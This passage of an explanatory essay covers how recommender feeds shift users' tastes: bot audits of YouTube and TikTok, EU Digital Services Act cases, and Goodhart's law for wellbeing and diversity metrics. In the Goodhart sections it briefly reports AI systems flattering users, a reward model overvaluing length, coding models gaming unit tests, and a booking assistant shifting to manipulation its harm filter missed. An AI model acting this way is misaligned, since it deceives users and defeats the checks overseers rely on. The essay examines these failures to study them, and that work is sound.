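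These are good reasons to be wary of surveys and outside judges, but respecting people's choices doesn't settle what to do when those choices conflict. Suppose Ruth blocks the videos on Sunday and unblocks them on Tuesday. She made both choices freely and gave something up each time. In some economic models of such behaviour, people give too much weight to immediate benefits, and in others a far-sighted self competes with an impulsive one, as in the two-system model of moreish content.

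Anwar and colleagues treat temptation as a separate property of each item. An item has an enrichment value u, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value v. She chooses the item with the highest

λ_C u + (1 − λ_C) v

and her rating afterwards depends on

λ_F u + (1 − λ_F) v

where λ_C and λ_F are the weights she gives to enrichment when choosing and when rating. Suppose a documentary has u = 8 and v = 2, and a humiliation video has u = 3 and v = 9. If λ_C is 0.3, the video wins by 7.2 to 3.8. If λ_F is 0.8, she rates the documentary higher, by 6.8 to 4.2. Nobody else has ranked her tastes, because both scores are her own.

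The model assumes that λ_F is larger than λ_C, on the grounds that people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. This is plausible when someone rates a film they watched last week, but less so when they rate something on the spot, such as by giving a flattering chatbot a thumbs-up. The evidence from payments and limits doesn't need this assumption. It consists of choices with real consequences, so someone who trusts choices has reason to accept it.

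People still disagree about which of a person's choices should have authority. Choices made in advance are not always right. Someone might set a limit out of guilt about a harmless pleasure, override it every week and never regret doing so, in which case the limit was probably the mistake. The case for calling Ruth's change harmful is much stronger if she blocks the videos repeatedly, regrets unblocking them, and still feels the same after learning how the site chose them.

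Bob would pass all of these tests. After his conversion he wants the conspiracy theories, would pay to keep them, sets no limits and has no regrets. To object to the change, an investigator would need evidence about how it happened, such as false claims in the videos that persuaded him, or an argument that his new beliefs were bad for him or for others, regardless of his own opinion of them.

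## Who can observe these shifts, and what do regulators require?

Only the platform can see everything its users saw and did, and only the platform can easily assign millions of them to different systems at random. Everyone else has a partial view:

| Source of evidence | What the feed showed | What people did | Randomised comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's logs and experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
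| Viewing records that users donate | Partly | Yes | No |
| Browser extensions | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Panels that track web browsing | No | Yes | No |
| Automated accounts | Yes | No | Yes, between accounts |

Even complete logs aren't enough on their own to establish what caused a user's behaviour. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. A simple count includes that click in the recommender's effect, but she might have searched for a hat anyway. Such counts had attributed roughly 10 to 30% of sites' activity to recommendations, which is probably too much. A platform can measure the actual effect by withholding recommendations from a random group of users.

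Withholding a safeguard in the same way can leave people at risk. According to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg and described in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), TikTok kept a control group of about 10% of its users without design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. We cannot tell from his case what the safeguard would have changed for him. But if TikTok chose the group at random, it was able to measure whether the safeguard worked.

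Outsiders who rely on donated records get data from a small, unrepresentative group of users. In the TikTok donation study, fewer than one in ten of the people surveyed supplied usable records, and people with the most signs of addiction were overrepresented among the donors. *Donate or Create?* (2025) found that people were considerably more likely to drop out when asked for their real social media posts than when asked to write new ones, and many cited privacy.

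The independent experiment on X came closest to matching the platform's ability to run experiments and observe users, because it combined random assignment with a browser extension and surveys. The researchers had to pay thousands of people to take part.

### What an automated account can prove

An automated account, or sockpuppet, is a program that uses a platform according to a fixed rule, such as watching every cooking video and skipping everything else. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) points out that the advantage of this method is that users' own activity doesn't obscure what the algorithm does. If two accounts with the same history follow different rules and their feeds diverge by more than chance would explain, the rules caused the difference.

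For the same reason, an automated account can show that a feed narrows but not that a person has changed. The programmer has fixed how the account responds to each kind of video, so it cannot undergo concept shift. If cooking rises from 9% of its feed to 45%, the account will watch five times as many cooking videos, but it will be no more likely to watch any given one.

Researchers have to show people a narrow feed to find out whether it changes them. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments that did this with altered YouTube recommendations. After each video, some participants got four suggestions mostly from the same political side as that video, while others got an even mix. The effects on polarisation were limited, but participants chose at most five videos in a session, so the results are weak evidence about the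 effects of months of use.

### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

Most audits with automated accounts also lack a comparison with what a real person would have watched. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed YouTube's suggestions. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one chose at random from the sidebar, and one chose at random from the homepage.

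On average, the bots that followed the recommender's suggestions watched videos that were less partisan than the person's, the opposite of what we would expect if the recommender pulled people towards extremes. The gap was small for people who mostly watched centrist news and large for the heaviest far-right viewers. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened it by 0.002 to 0.003, on a scale where the standard deviation between videos is 0.08, so thirty such videos would widen it by roughly one standard deviation.

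In another experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to watching videos from a centrist's history. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right videos after the bots had watched 30 to 40 of these. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after a long far-right history, and still showed a few far-right videos after the bots had watched 90.

This is the clearest design so far for separating a recommender's influence from a viewer's choices. The results apply to YouTube on desktop computers after its 2019 algorithm change. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected the recommendations.

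The design also treats a person's own choices as their preferences, whatever produced them. If YouTube had drawn someone towards the far right in 2018, the experiment would count them as a person with far-right preferences. Experiments that switch off a feed for long-standing users have the same limitation. If one of the 15 videos on a homepage is extreme, a bot that picks at random will usually miss it, while a susceptible person might click on it every time. The results show that following YouTube's suggestions blindly led to milder viewing in early 2023, but they don't show that YouTube had never changed anyone.

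### Recent audits of TikTok

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* used a similar idea to test whether users can undo personalisation. The researchers replayed one account's history to TikTok's servers to create copies of it, then made the copies behave differently. In one test, copies that kept watching cooking videos got a feed with 30.5% cooking, compared with 16% for copies that skipped them and 4.75% for copies that watched them and then pressed "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share in an unpersonalised feed. But the button is hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

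The researchers then ran 15 longer tests, on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In 11 of them, accounts that had been skipping a topic and then began watching it again got significantly more of it than copies that kept skipping. Such "relapses" were less common after accounts had used the button. A relapse might mean that the feed is serving a renewed interest, or that it is undoing an attempt to quit, as it could for Ruth and her humiliation videos. Tests with automated accounts cannot distinguish the two, because the accounts have no wish to quit.

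In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts for 10 to 16 days each. A language model decided whether each video matched an account's assigned interest, and the account watched, liked and bookmarked the matches. Personalisation was much stronger for cooking than for the flat-earth theory, vaccines or climate change, where TikTok tended to steer accounts towards neutral material. TikTok did strongly reinforce an interest in US politics, and the political videos drifted towards opposition to right-wing politics.

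Earlier audits found the opposite skew. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, for example, found a skew towards Republican content. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the country may explain their result. The audits also used different accounts and methods, so the contrast doesn't prove that the algorithm changed, but it shows that generalising from one audit to another year or topic is risky.

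### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires companies to assess systemic risks, including how the design of their recommenders influences those risks, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

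Proving a breach of these duties takes less evidence than proving scientifically that an app changed its users. The Commission can establish a breach by showing that a company failed to examine a risk properly, or that its safeguards don't work.

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment shows how little a company may measure. In it, TikTok acknowledges that recommendations can narrow what people see, and that repeatedly viewing videos on some themes can harm wellbeing even if every video follows the rules. Its main safeguard, "dispersion", is meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos on those themes. But Isola finds that the report doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates, and gives little information about what users see after a first video. TikTok supports its "medium" rating of the remaining risk with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules, but this number cannot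 show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that stay up. TikTok also judges its user controls by how many people adopt them, not by how their feeds change.

Article 40 could let outsiders fill such gaps. It entitles qualifying researchers to data already public on a platform. Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to apply through national regulators for internal data to study systemic risks. The internal data could in principle include the results of a platform's own randomised tests, which automated accounts cannot replace.

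In October 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over access to public data, and it still described them as preliminary in November 2026. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million in a final decision, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

### The cases on addictive design

A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case. The company can then inspect the evidence and reply. Only a final decision can establish a breach and impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

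On 6 February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission also considered TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss. It drew on TikTok's internal data and documents, published research and interviews with experts.

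Both indicators were associated with signs of addiction in the TikTok donation study, so they can help identify users to investigate, but neither proves that a user is addicted.

The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

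The case against Meta followed on 10 July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) accuses the company of disregarding information about minors' use at night, and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. It adds that Meta's time-management tools, including those switched on by default for teenagers, don't meaningfully reduce use. A randomised experiment could test this last claim directly, but the announcement gives no usage figures. Such tools can work if they are hard to ignore, as the binding limits did in the screen-time experiment.

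The Commission asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommenders focus less on engagement. Meta could then defend itself against the findings. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls their legal basis "contestable" and argues that they matter mainly for strategic and symbolic reasons. A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram was still under way in July.

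### The case on rabbit holes

The findings against TikTok of 6 November 2026 concern its recommender. Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and studied some 20,000 videos with advice from specialists in mental health and recommender design. Martin reports that they chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as those in the "SkinnyTok" trend, because the alleged harm comes from repetition.

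The Commission says dispersion does too little to reduce repetition, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. It says the algorithm prioritises viewing time over users' requests to see less of something.

The audit with copied accounts supports only part of this. Its accounts watched the cooking videos before pressing the button, and the videos still almost disappeared, so the button outweighed viewing time in that test. But a topic returned once accounts resumed watching it, which is more consistent with the Commission's description. The audit did not cover videos about sadness, and TikTok may treat them differently. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) cites Amnesty International research in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about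 suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour.

All of this evidence is about feeds. For the effect on users, the Commission relies in its public account on expert judgement about repeated exposure. It doesn't report a comparison between people with and without the safeguards, though TikTok's control group might have provided one.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that misrepresented how the platform works. TikTok's formal response was still due in mid-November.

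This was the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok under the DSA, and the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) notes that the company has so far faced no far-reaching consequences. Dittmer blames a slow process that starts from platforms' own risk reports and requires regulators to prove those reports inadequate. She wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would partly meet her demands by barring platforms from relying only on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

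Officials said they had spent two and a half years building their testing methods and "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". They have kept the specific methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which also prevents independent researchers from checking the results.

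## What happens when wellbeing and diversity measures become targets?

The European Commission keeps its tests secret to guard against a general problem, which the economist Charles Goodhart described in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". People now call this Goodhart's law, and usually state it as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure".

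An operator worried about what engagement does to its users might also track how they rate their wellbeing, how varied their feeds are, or how long they stay up watching. These measures are proxies too, so if a ranking model learns to improve them, or engineers earn bonuses for doing so, the numbers can improve without users being any better off.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. If M is the measure and G is the goal, then in the simplest case

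M = G + error

and whatever scores highest on M probably had a lucky error as well as a high G. Suppose an operator surveys the users of 20 versions of its feed, and the survey's errors vary as much as the real differences in wellbeing do. If the winner scores 0.4 points above average, the best estimate of its real advantage is 0.2. Every measure has some error, so this is unavoidable, but an analyst who knows the size of the error can allow for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, therefore considers this kind the easiest to deal with.

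Extremal Goodhart occurs when an operator pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. Suppose people whose feeds cover two topics rate their satisfaction at 5.7 out of 10, and people whose feeds cover five topics rate it at 6.5. A straight line through these points predicts 9.2 for fifteen topics. But satisfaction might peak at ten topics, return to 6.5 at fifteen and fall to 5 at twenty, because little in the feed would still interest the reader. The decline is harder to anticipate than random error because data from narrow feeds contain no sign of it.

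In causal Goodhart, the operator's action breaks the link between measure and goal. People who can't sleep may watch videos to pass the time, so night use correlates with insomnia. If the site closes at midnight, its night use falls to zero, but the insomniacs still lie awake or open another app. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained to score answers may learn to reward length. Selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

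In adversarial Goodhart, someone else who knows the measure exploits it to pursue a different goal. If a video site gives extra reach to creators who cover many topics, a creator can tag one football clip as sport, travel, health and history. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it. They also discuss the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

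*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of this list, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional one seems remote from Goodhart's original law. The second objection is fair, because in the survey example nothing collapses and the winning version is still the best choice on the available evidence. But the categories help in choosing a remedy, because discounting a score corrects for random error but not for a creator who lies.

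Optimising a proxy measure too hard can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that which one happens depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. If such errors are common enough, the highest-scoring items are mostly ones that the measure scores wrongly. A recommender that searches billions of items for the highest score is especially likely to find these items.

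### Better scores with nobody better off

A site asks its 1,000 users to rate their wellbeing out of 10. Of these, 800 answer 7 and 200 answer 2, so the mean is 6.0. Then 100 of the unhappy users leave. The mean among the remaining 900 is (800 × 7 + 100 × 2) / 900, or 6.4. Nobody's answer has changed, so the whole improvement is due to covariate shift. To reach 6.4 by helping people, the site would have had to raise all 200 unhappy users from 2 to 4, which is probably much harder than getting half of them to leave. Training the site's feed to raise the mean therefore creates an incentive to drive unhappy people away.

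The remedy is to keep surveying the people who left. If they still answer 2, the mean for the original 1,000 stays at 6.0. If leaving improved their wellbeing and they now answer 5, the mean rises to 6.3, a real gain that came from leaving the site and for which the site deserves little credit.

Diversity scores can be just as misleading. Suppose a reader's news page has five stories about football and five about politics, and she reads two of each. The effective number of topics is 2 for what she sees and 2 for what she reads. To meet its own target for diversity of exposure, the operator adds ten stories on ten other topics. She scrolls past all of them and reads the same four stories. The effective number of topics she sees rises to 8.9, while the number she reads is still 2.

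The operator could instead target the diversity of what she reads. For each new topic, the system might then find the one headline lurid enough to make her click. Her reading would cover ten more topics, but she wouldn't have become interested in any of them.

### What engagement misses about niche tastes

An ignored story can still be useful, because the system can learn from it that the reader isn't interested. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows why a system that maximises engagement may never test readers' interests in this way, and what its users lose as a result.

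In their model, a system shows a user two items at each visit, and she picks one or neither. A popular item has the same average value to everyone. A niche item has a value of (1 − p)/p to a small fraction p of users and −1 to everyone else, so its average value is zero. Each choice also varies randomly, to represent mood and circumstance. Engagement measures only whether she picks an item, while utility also measures the item's value to her.

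Suppose a popular item is worth 1 and p is 0.1%, so one user in a thousand is a fan of a niche item, which is worth 999 to her. If the system offers two popular items, each user has an 84% chance of picking something. If it replaces one of them with the niche item, that chance falls to 76% for the other 999 users and rises to almost 100% for the fan. Her engagement can rise by only 16 percentage points, however much she loves the item. Besbes and colleagues prove that when p is small enough, always showing everyone popular items maximises engagement.

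They compare this with a policy that starts everyone on one popular and one niche item, and drops the niche item once a user's choices suggest that she isn't a fan. For nearly everyone this takes about one visit. The table compares the second policy with showing only popular items, for the case where fans are very rare. A higher discount factor means a more patient platform.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
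|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The test reduces engagement a little, and only once, but the fans benefit at every later visit, so a platform that plans for the long term gives up almost nothing. An operator that looks only at engagement would see a loss of about a tenth of a percent and would have no reason to accept it.

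The 53% is an average in which one user gains enormously and the other 999 lose slightly, and its size follows from the assumption that rarer tastes are stronger. The misalignment also appeared in simulations with less extreme assumptions, in which the platform didn't know how much users valued each item, but only for some distributions of niche tastes. Users in the model have fixed tastes and never tire of anything or regret a choice, so the model describes a system that serves people badly without changing them.

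The better policy never measures utility, so there is no utility score to inflate. It also stops showing the reader stories she ignores once it has learned that she doesn't want them, whereas a diversity target rewards the operator for showing her such stories every day.

### The reminders that kept people up

The sleep-reminder experiment by Luo and colleagues may be a case of a live recommender discovering hidden tastes by accident. It ran on one of China's largest platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded video clips reminding users to go to bed, and most of the clips lasted under thirty seconds. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the clips' night-time ranking scores by a constant for a randomly chosen 10% of its registered users. It removed the boost for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed, so the campaign changed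 at most one of the 400 or so videos in an average user's daily feed.

Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group. Only 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the other group. The rises of 14.75% in late-night use and 2.18% in total use, mentioned earlier, are averages for the whole campaign group. If the reminders caused the entire difference, people who received one because of the campaign used the app about 93% more at night and 14% more overall.

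People who never opened the app at night showed no effect, and neither did live-stream viewing, which the boost did not cover. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1.0% higher for six weeks and then became indistinguishable from normal, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

The researchers call their explanation forced exploration, because the campaign made the recommender try celebrity content on users who had been getting too little of it. Ordinary feedback had been too sparse to change the recommender's policy, but the reminders produced a response large enough to change it, and the new policy outlasted the campaign.

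The content of the feeds gives this account some support. Over the following eight weeks, games, anime and sport took up a larger share of the campaign group's recommendations, and books and civic news a smaller one. The categories that gained tended to be those that celebrity fans were seeing before the experiment. People also watched a larger proportion of what the system recommended in almost every category, whether or not it related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues think this counts against the idea that the clips simply advertised celebrity content, though they can't rule out that the clips made people fonder of the platform in general.

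Other details fit less well. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6% in relative terms over those eight weeks, compared with 3.9% for games. If people watch more games and anime at night, the longer nights might have caused the change in the feed, rather than the reverse. The theory also predicts that the recommender would learn most about users it had been showing a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups of users are small enough to be due to chance. The effect is also surprisingly large for a single half-minute clip.

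The recommender in this experiment had no wellbeing target, so nobody gamed a wellbeing score. According to the researchers, the reminders were meant to protect users but became training data because the platform delivered them through the same feed its recommender learns from. The recommender treated people's responses to a celebrity telling them to sleep like any other sign of interest.

It is hard to say whether this was better service or more compulsion. If the researchers are right, people received videos they would have wanted all along, and the higher proportion they watched suggests a better match. But much of the extra viewing took place between 1 and 5 a.m., when the platform wanted people to watch less. Late-night use also remained higher after the effect on total use had faded, so some viewing may have moved from the day into the night. Even a good match can be compulsive, since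 people may find it hardest to stop watching the videos that suit them best.

Luo and colleagues measured only use, so they leave the effect on wellbeing open. The platform could have asked both groups how well they had slept, or offered both groups a night-time limit and counted who set one. It could also have shown the reminder outside the feed, or excluded responses to the reminder from training. The researchers suggest platforms could run such campaigns deliberately to discover hidden tastes, but acknowledge that this would conflict with using the campaigns to protect people.

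### Facebook's meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Facebook adopted a target that it justified partly by wellbeing. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he was changing product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He said research showed that using social media to connect with people we care about "can be good for our well-being" (GBH, 2018). Fortune (2018) reported that time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement were likely to fall.

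In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) explained that Facebook already used reactions, comments and shares to rank posts. It would now also predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends, and rank those higher. It would give posts from friends and family priority over those from publishers and businesses.

The plan was vulnerable to at least two of the four mechanisms. Close friendships may lead people both to talk more online and to feel better, in which case a feed that provokes more comments would not improve wellbeing, an example of causal Goodhart. The plan also used a kind of engagement, back-and-forth discussion, to measure meaningful interaction, so a bitter argument between cousins would count as meaningful.

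Mosseri wrote that goading people into commenting didn't count as meaningful interaction, and that Facebook would keep demoting posts that did it. But he also told publishers that live videos got six times as many interactions as regular ones, and that pages whose posts prompted conversations between friends would lose less of their audience. A publisher could reasonably conclude that it should provoke as many replies as possible without obviously asking for them. The announcement didn't name a measure of wellbeing that could have shown whether the change worked.

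### Predicting what people would have answered

A platform can instead ask people whether they were glad to have seen something. Surveys cover only a small fraction of users and items, so to rank everything by satisfaction, the platform must train a model to predict what each person would have answered. It can then add the prediction to the ranking score. Besbes and colleagues note that many commercial recommenders already use signals other than engagement as proxies for utility.

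A predicted survey answer is a proxy for the real answer, which is a proxy for what the person got out of the video. If the model predicts answers from clicks and viewing time, it may bring back the errors that the survey was meant to correct. Ranking by the prediction also favours items that the model overrates. The real answers can be wrong too, as when users gave high ratings to chat assistants that flattered them.

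Continued surveys let the operator measure part of this damage. Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 for the videos at the top of people's feeds, and viewers who see those videos rate them 3.9. The model has overrated the videos it selected by an average of 0.6 points. If the gap grows with each retraining, the prediction is becoming less useful as a measure. The check can't detect errors in viewers' ratings, because it uses those ratings as the standard.

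### How TikTok judged its screen-time tools

Documents from lawsuits describe how TikTok decided whether its protective tools worked. In October 2024, the Kentucky Attorney General (2024) filed a complaint that quoted internal messages and studies. The state had tried to black out the confidential passages, but reporters could copy the text underneath, and a judge later sealed the document. The company's opponents chose these extracts, and TikTok said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024, *States probed TikTok for years*).

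One of TikTok's tools prompts teenagers to stop after 60 minutes a day by default. According to the complaint, TikTok judged the tool's success by three measures, including "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". The Manila Bulletin (2024) reports the allegation that reducing teenagers' screen time was not among the three, and that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the tool cut their use by more than 10%. In TikTok's test, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4%.

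The complaint describes similar reasoning about screen-time management in general. TikTok's head of research and development would accept a 5% drop in time spent among groups such as minors and excessive users if it didn't reduce retention. Staff didn't expect a significant drop, because the feature would only improve awareness. An employee wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and added that the tools should improve users' experience and satisfaction and so contribute to daily use and retention. Allyn and colleagues report that an executive called the app's videos telling people to take a break a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective". The Nebraska Attorney General's *Released Excerpts from Internal TikTok Documents* attributes to the company a similar view of age verification and parental controls.

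If the documents are representative, the company's target was public trust in itself, which favourable coverage could raise even if teenagers' screen time did not fall. The tool's failure may not have been accidental, because the company would have treated a larger effect on screen time as a reason to redesign it.

### Keeping a measure out of training

A simple defence is to keep some measures of wellbeing or diversity away from the system that ranks the feed. The coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues supports this, since only tests that played no part in training revealed how bad the model's code was. Williams and colleagues instead used a judgement of harm to filter a booking assistant's training data, and the assistant then switched to a kind of manipulation that the filter missed.

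A withheld measure detects only what it covers. In the same experiments, public tests for toxicity and flattery missed the harm to a vulnerable minority.

Staff who use a withheld measure to choose between releases are still optimising it, only more slowly. Suppose engineers build ten versions of a feed every quarter and release the one that scores best on a wellbeing survey that no model has trained on. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, with half of the variation coming from real differences in wellbeing and half from quirks that make people answer more cheerfully, such as showing the survey after a funny video. The top-scoring version will be about 0.15 points above average, and half of that lead will come from quirks. If the gains accumulate, eight releases over two years will raise the score by 1.2 points but wellbeing by only 0.6.

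Choosing releases by their survey results is the same kind of selection as the outer loop that revealed hidden incentives in the unit tests. It is slow because each choice carries little information. Choosing one of ten versions eight times conveys at most about 27 bits, or 27 yes-or-no answers, while a ranking model trained on the survey could learn from millions of responses. An operator can slow the selection further by using the survey only to reject bad releases, and by keeping another measure that nobody consults when choosing.

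### Panels, combinations and limits

Surveying a new random panel each time prevents a system from adapting to the particular people who answer. It also avoids asking the same people so often that they become bored or start answering strategically. But drawing each new panel from current users would make the problem of departures worse. In the wellbeing example, the panel would include none of the 100 people who left, and the measured mean would be about 6.4. The panel should be drawn from everyone who was using the site on a fixed date, including those who have since left. A new panel also doesn't fix a badly chosen question, since new people will misinterpret it in the same way.

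Using several measures helps when they fail for different reasons. An operator that tracked both what the news reader was shown and what she read would notice that the ten extra stories had changed only what she was shown. But Manheim and Garrabrant note that multiple metrics can run into similar problems, and if an operator adds them up with fixed weights, the total is just another single measure. Measures can also share an error, as OpenAI's measures of users' reactions did before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The doubts came from staff who had tried the model by hand, which suggests that a different kind of judgement may be more useful than another measure based on the same users.

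An operator can also treat a measure as a limit instead of an objective. An operator that requires at least four topics in every feed has no reason to push the number to twenty, so it is less likely to reach the point where more variety makes people less satisfied. A cap on preference shifts, the stricter alternative to a penalty, is also a limit. Still, in Manheim and Garrabrant's model, a regulator that permits everything above a threshold selects partly for items that score higher than they should. A system can also meet a limit with whatever items are easiest to add, like the stories that the news reader scrolled past.

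The TikTok documents show that choosing what to limit matters as much as deciding to set a limit. According to Kentucky, the company limited how much a protective tool could reduce viewing time. A limit in the other direction would have required the tool to reduce use among the heaviest teenage users by some minimum amount.

### Audits as targets

Outside auditors have less reason than a company to prefer a flattering measure, and they can use tests that its engineers have never seen. Auditors with legal powers can also find out how the company judges itself. Allyn and colleagues report that the documents about TikTok's screen-time tools came from an investigation by 14 state attorneys general that lasted more than two years. The documents revealed that favourable coverage was a measure of success, which automated accounts watching videos could not have discovered.

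But a regular audit with penalties is also a target, so Campbell's law applies to it. A company that knows which topics the auditors check can reduce repetition only in those. An auditor could draw new topics and accounts at random for each round and publish the old ones once it stops using them, instead of keeping its whole method secret as the Commission does.
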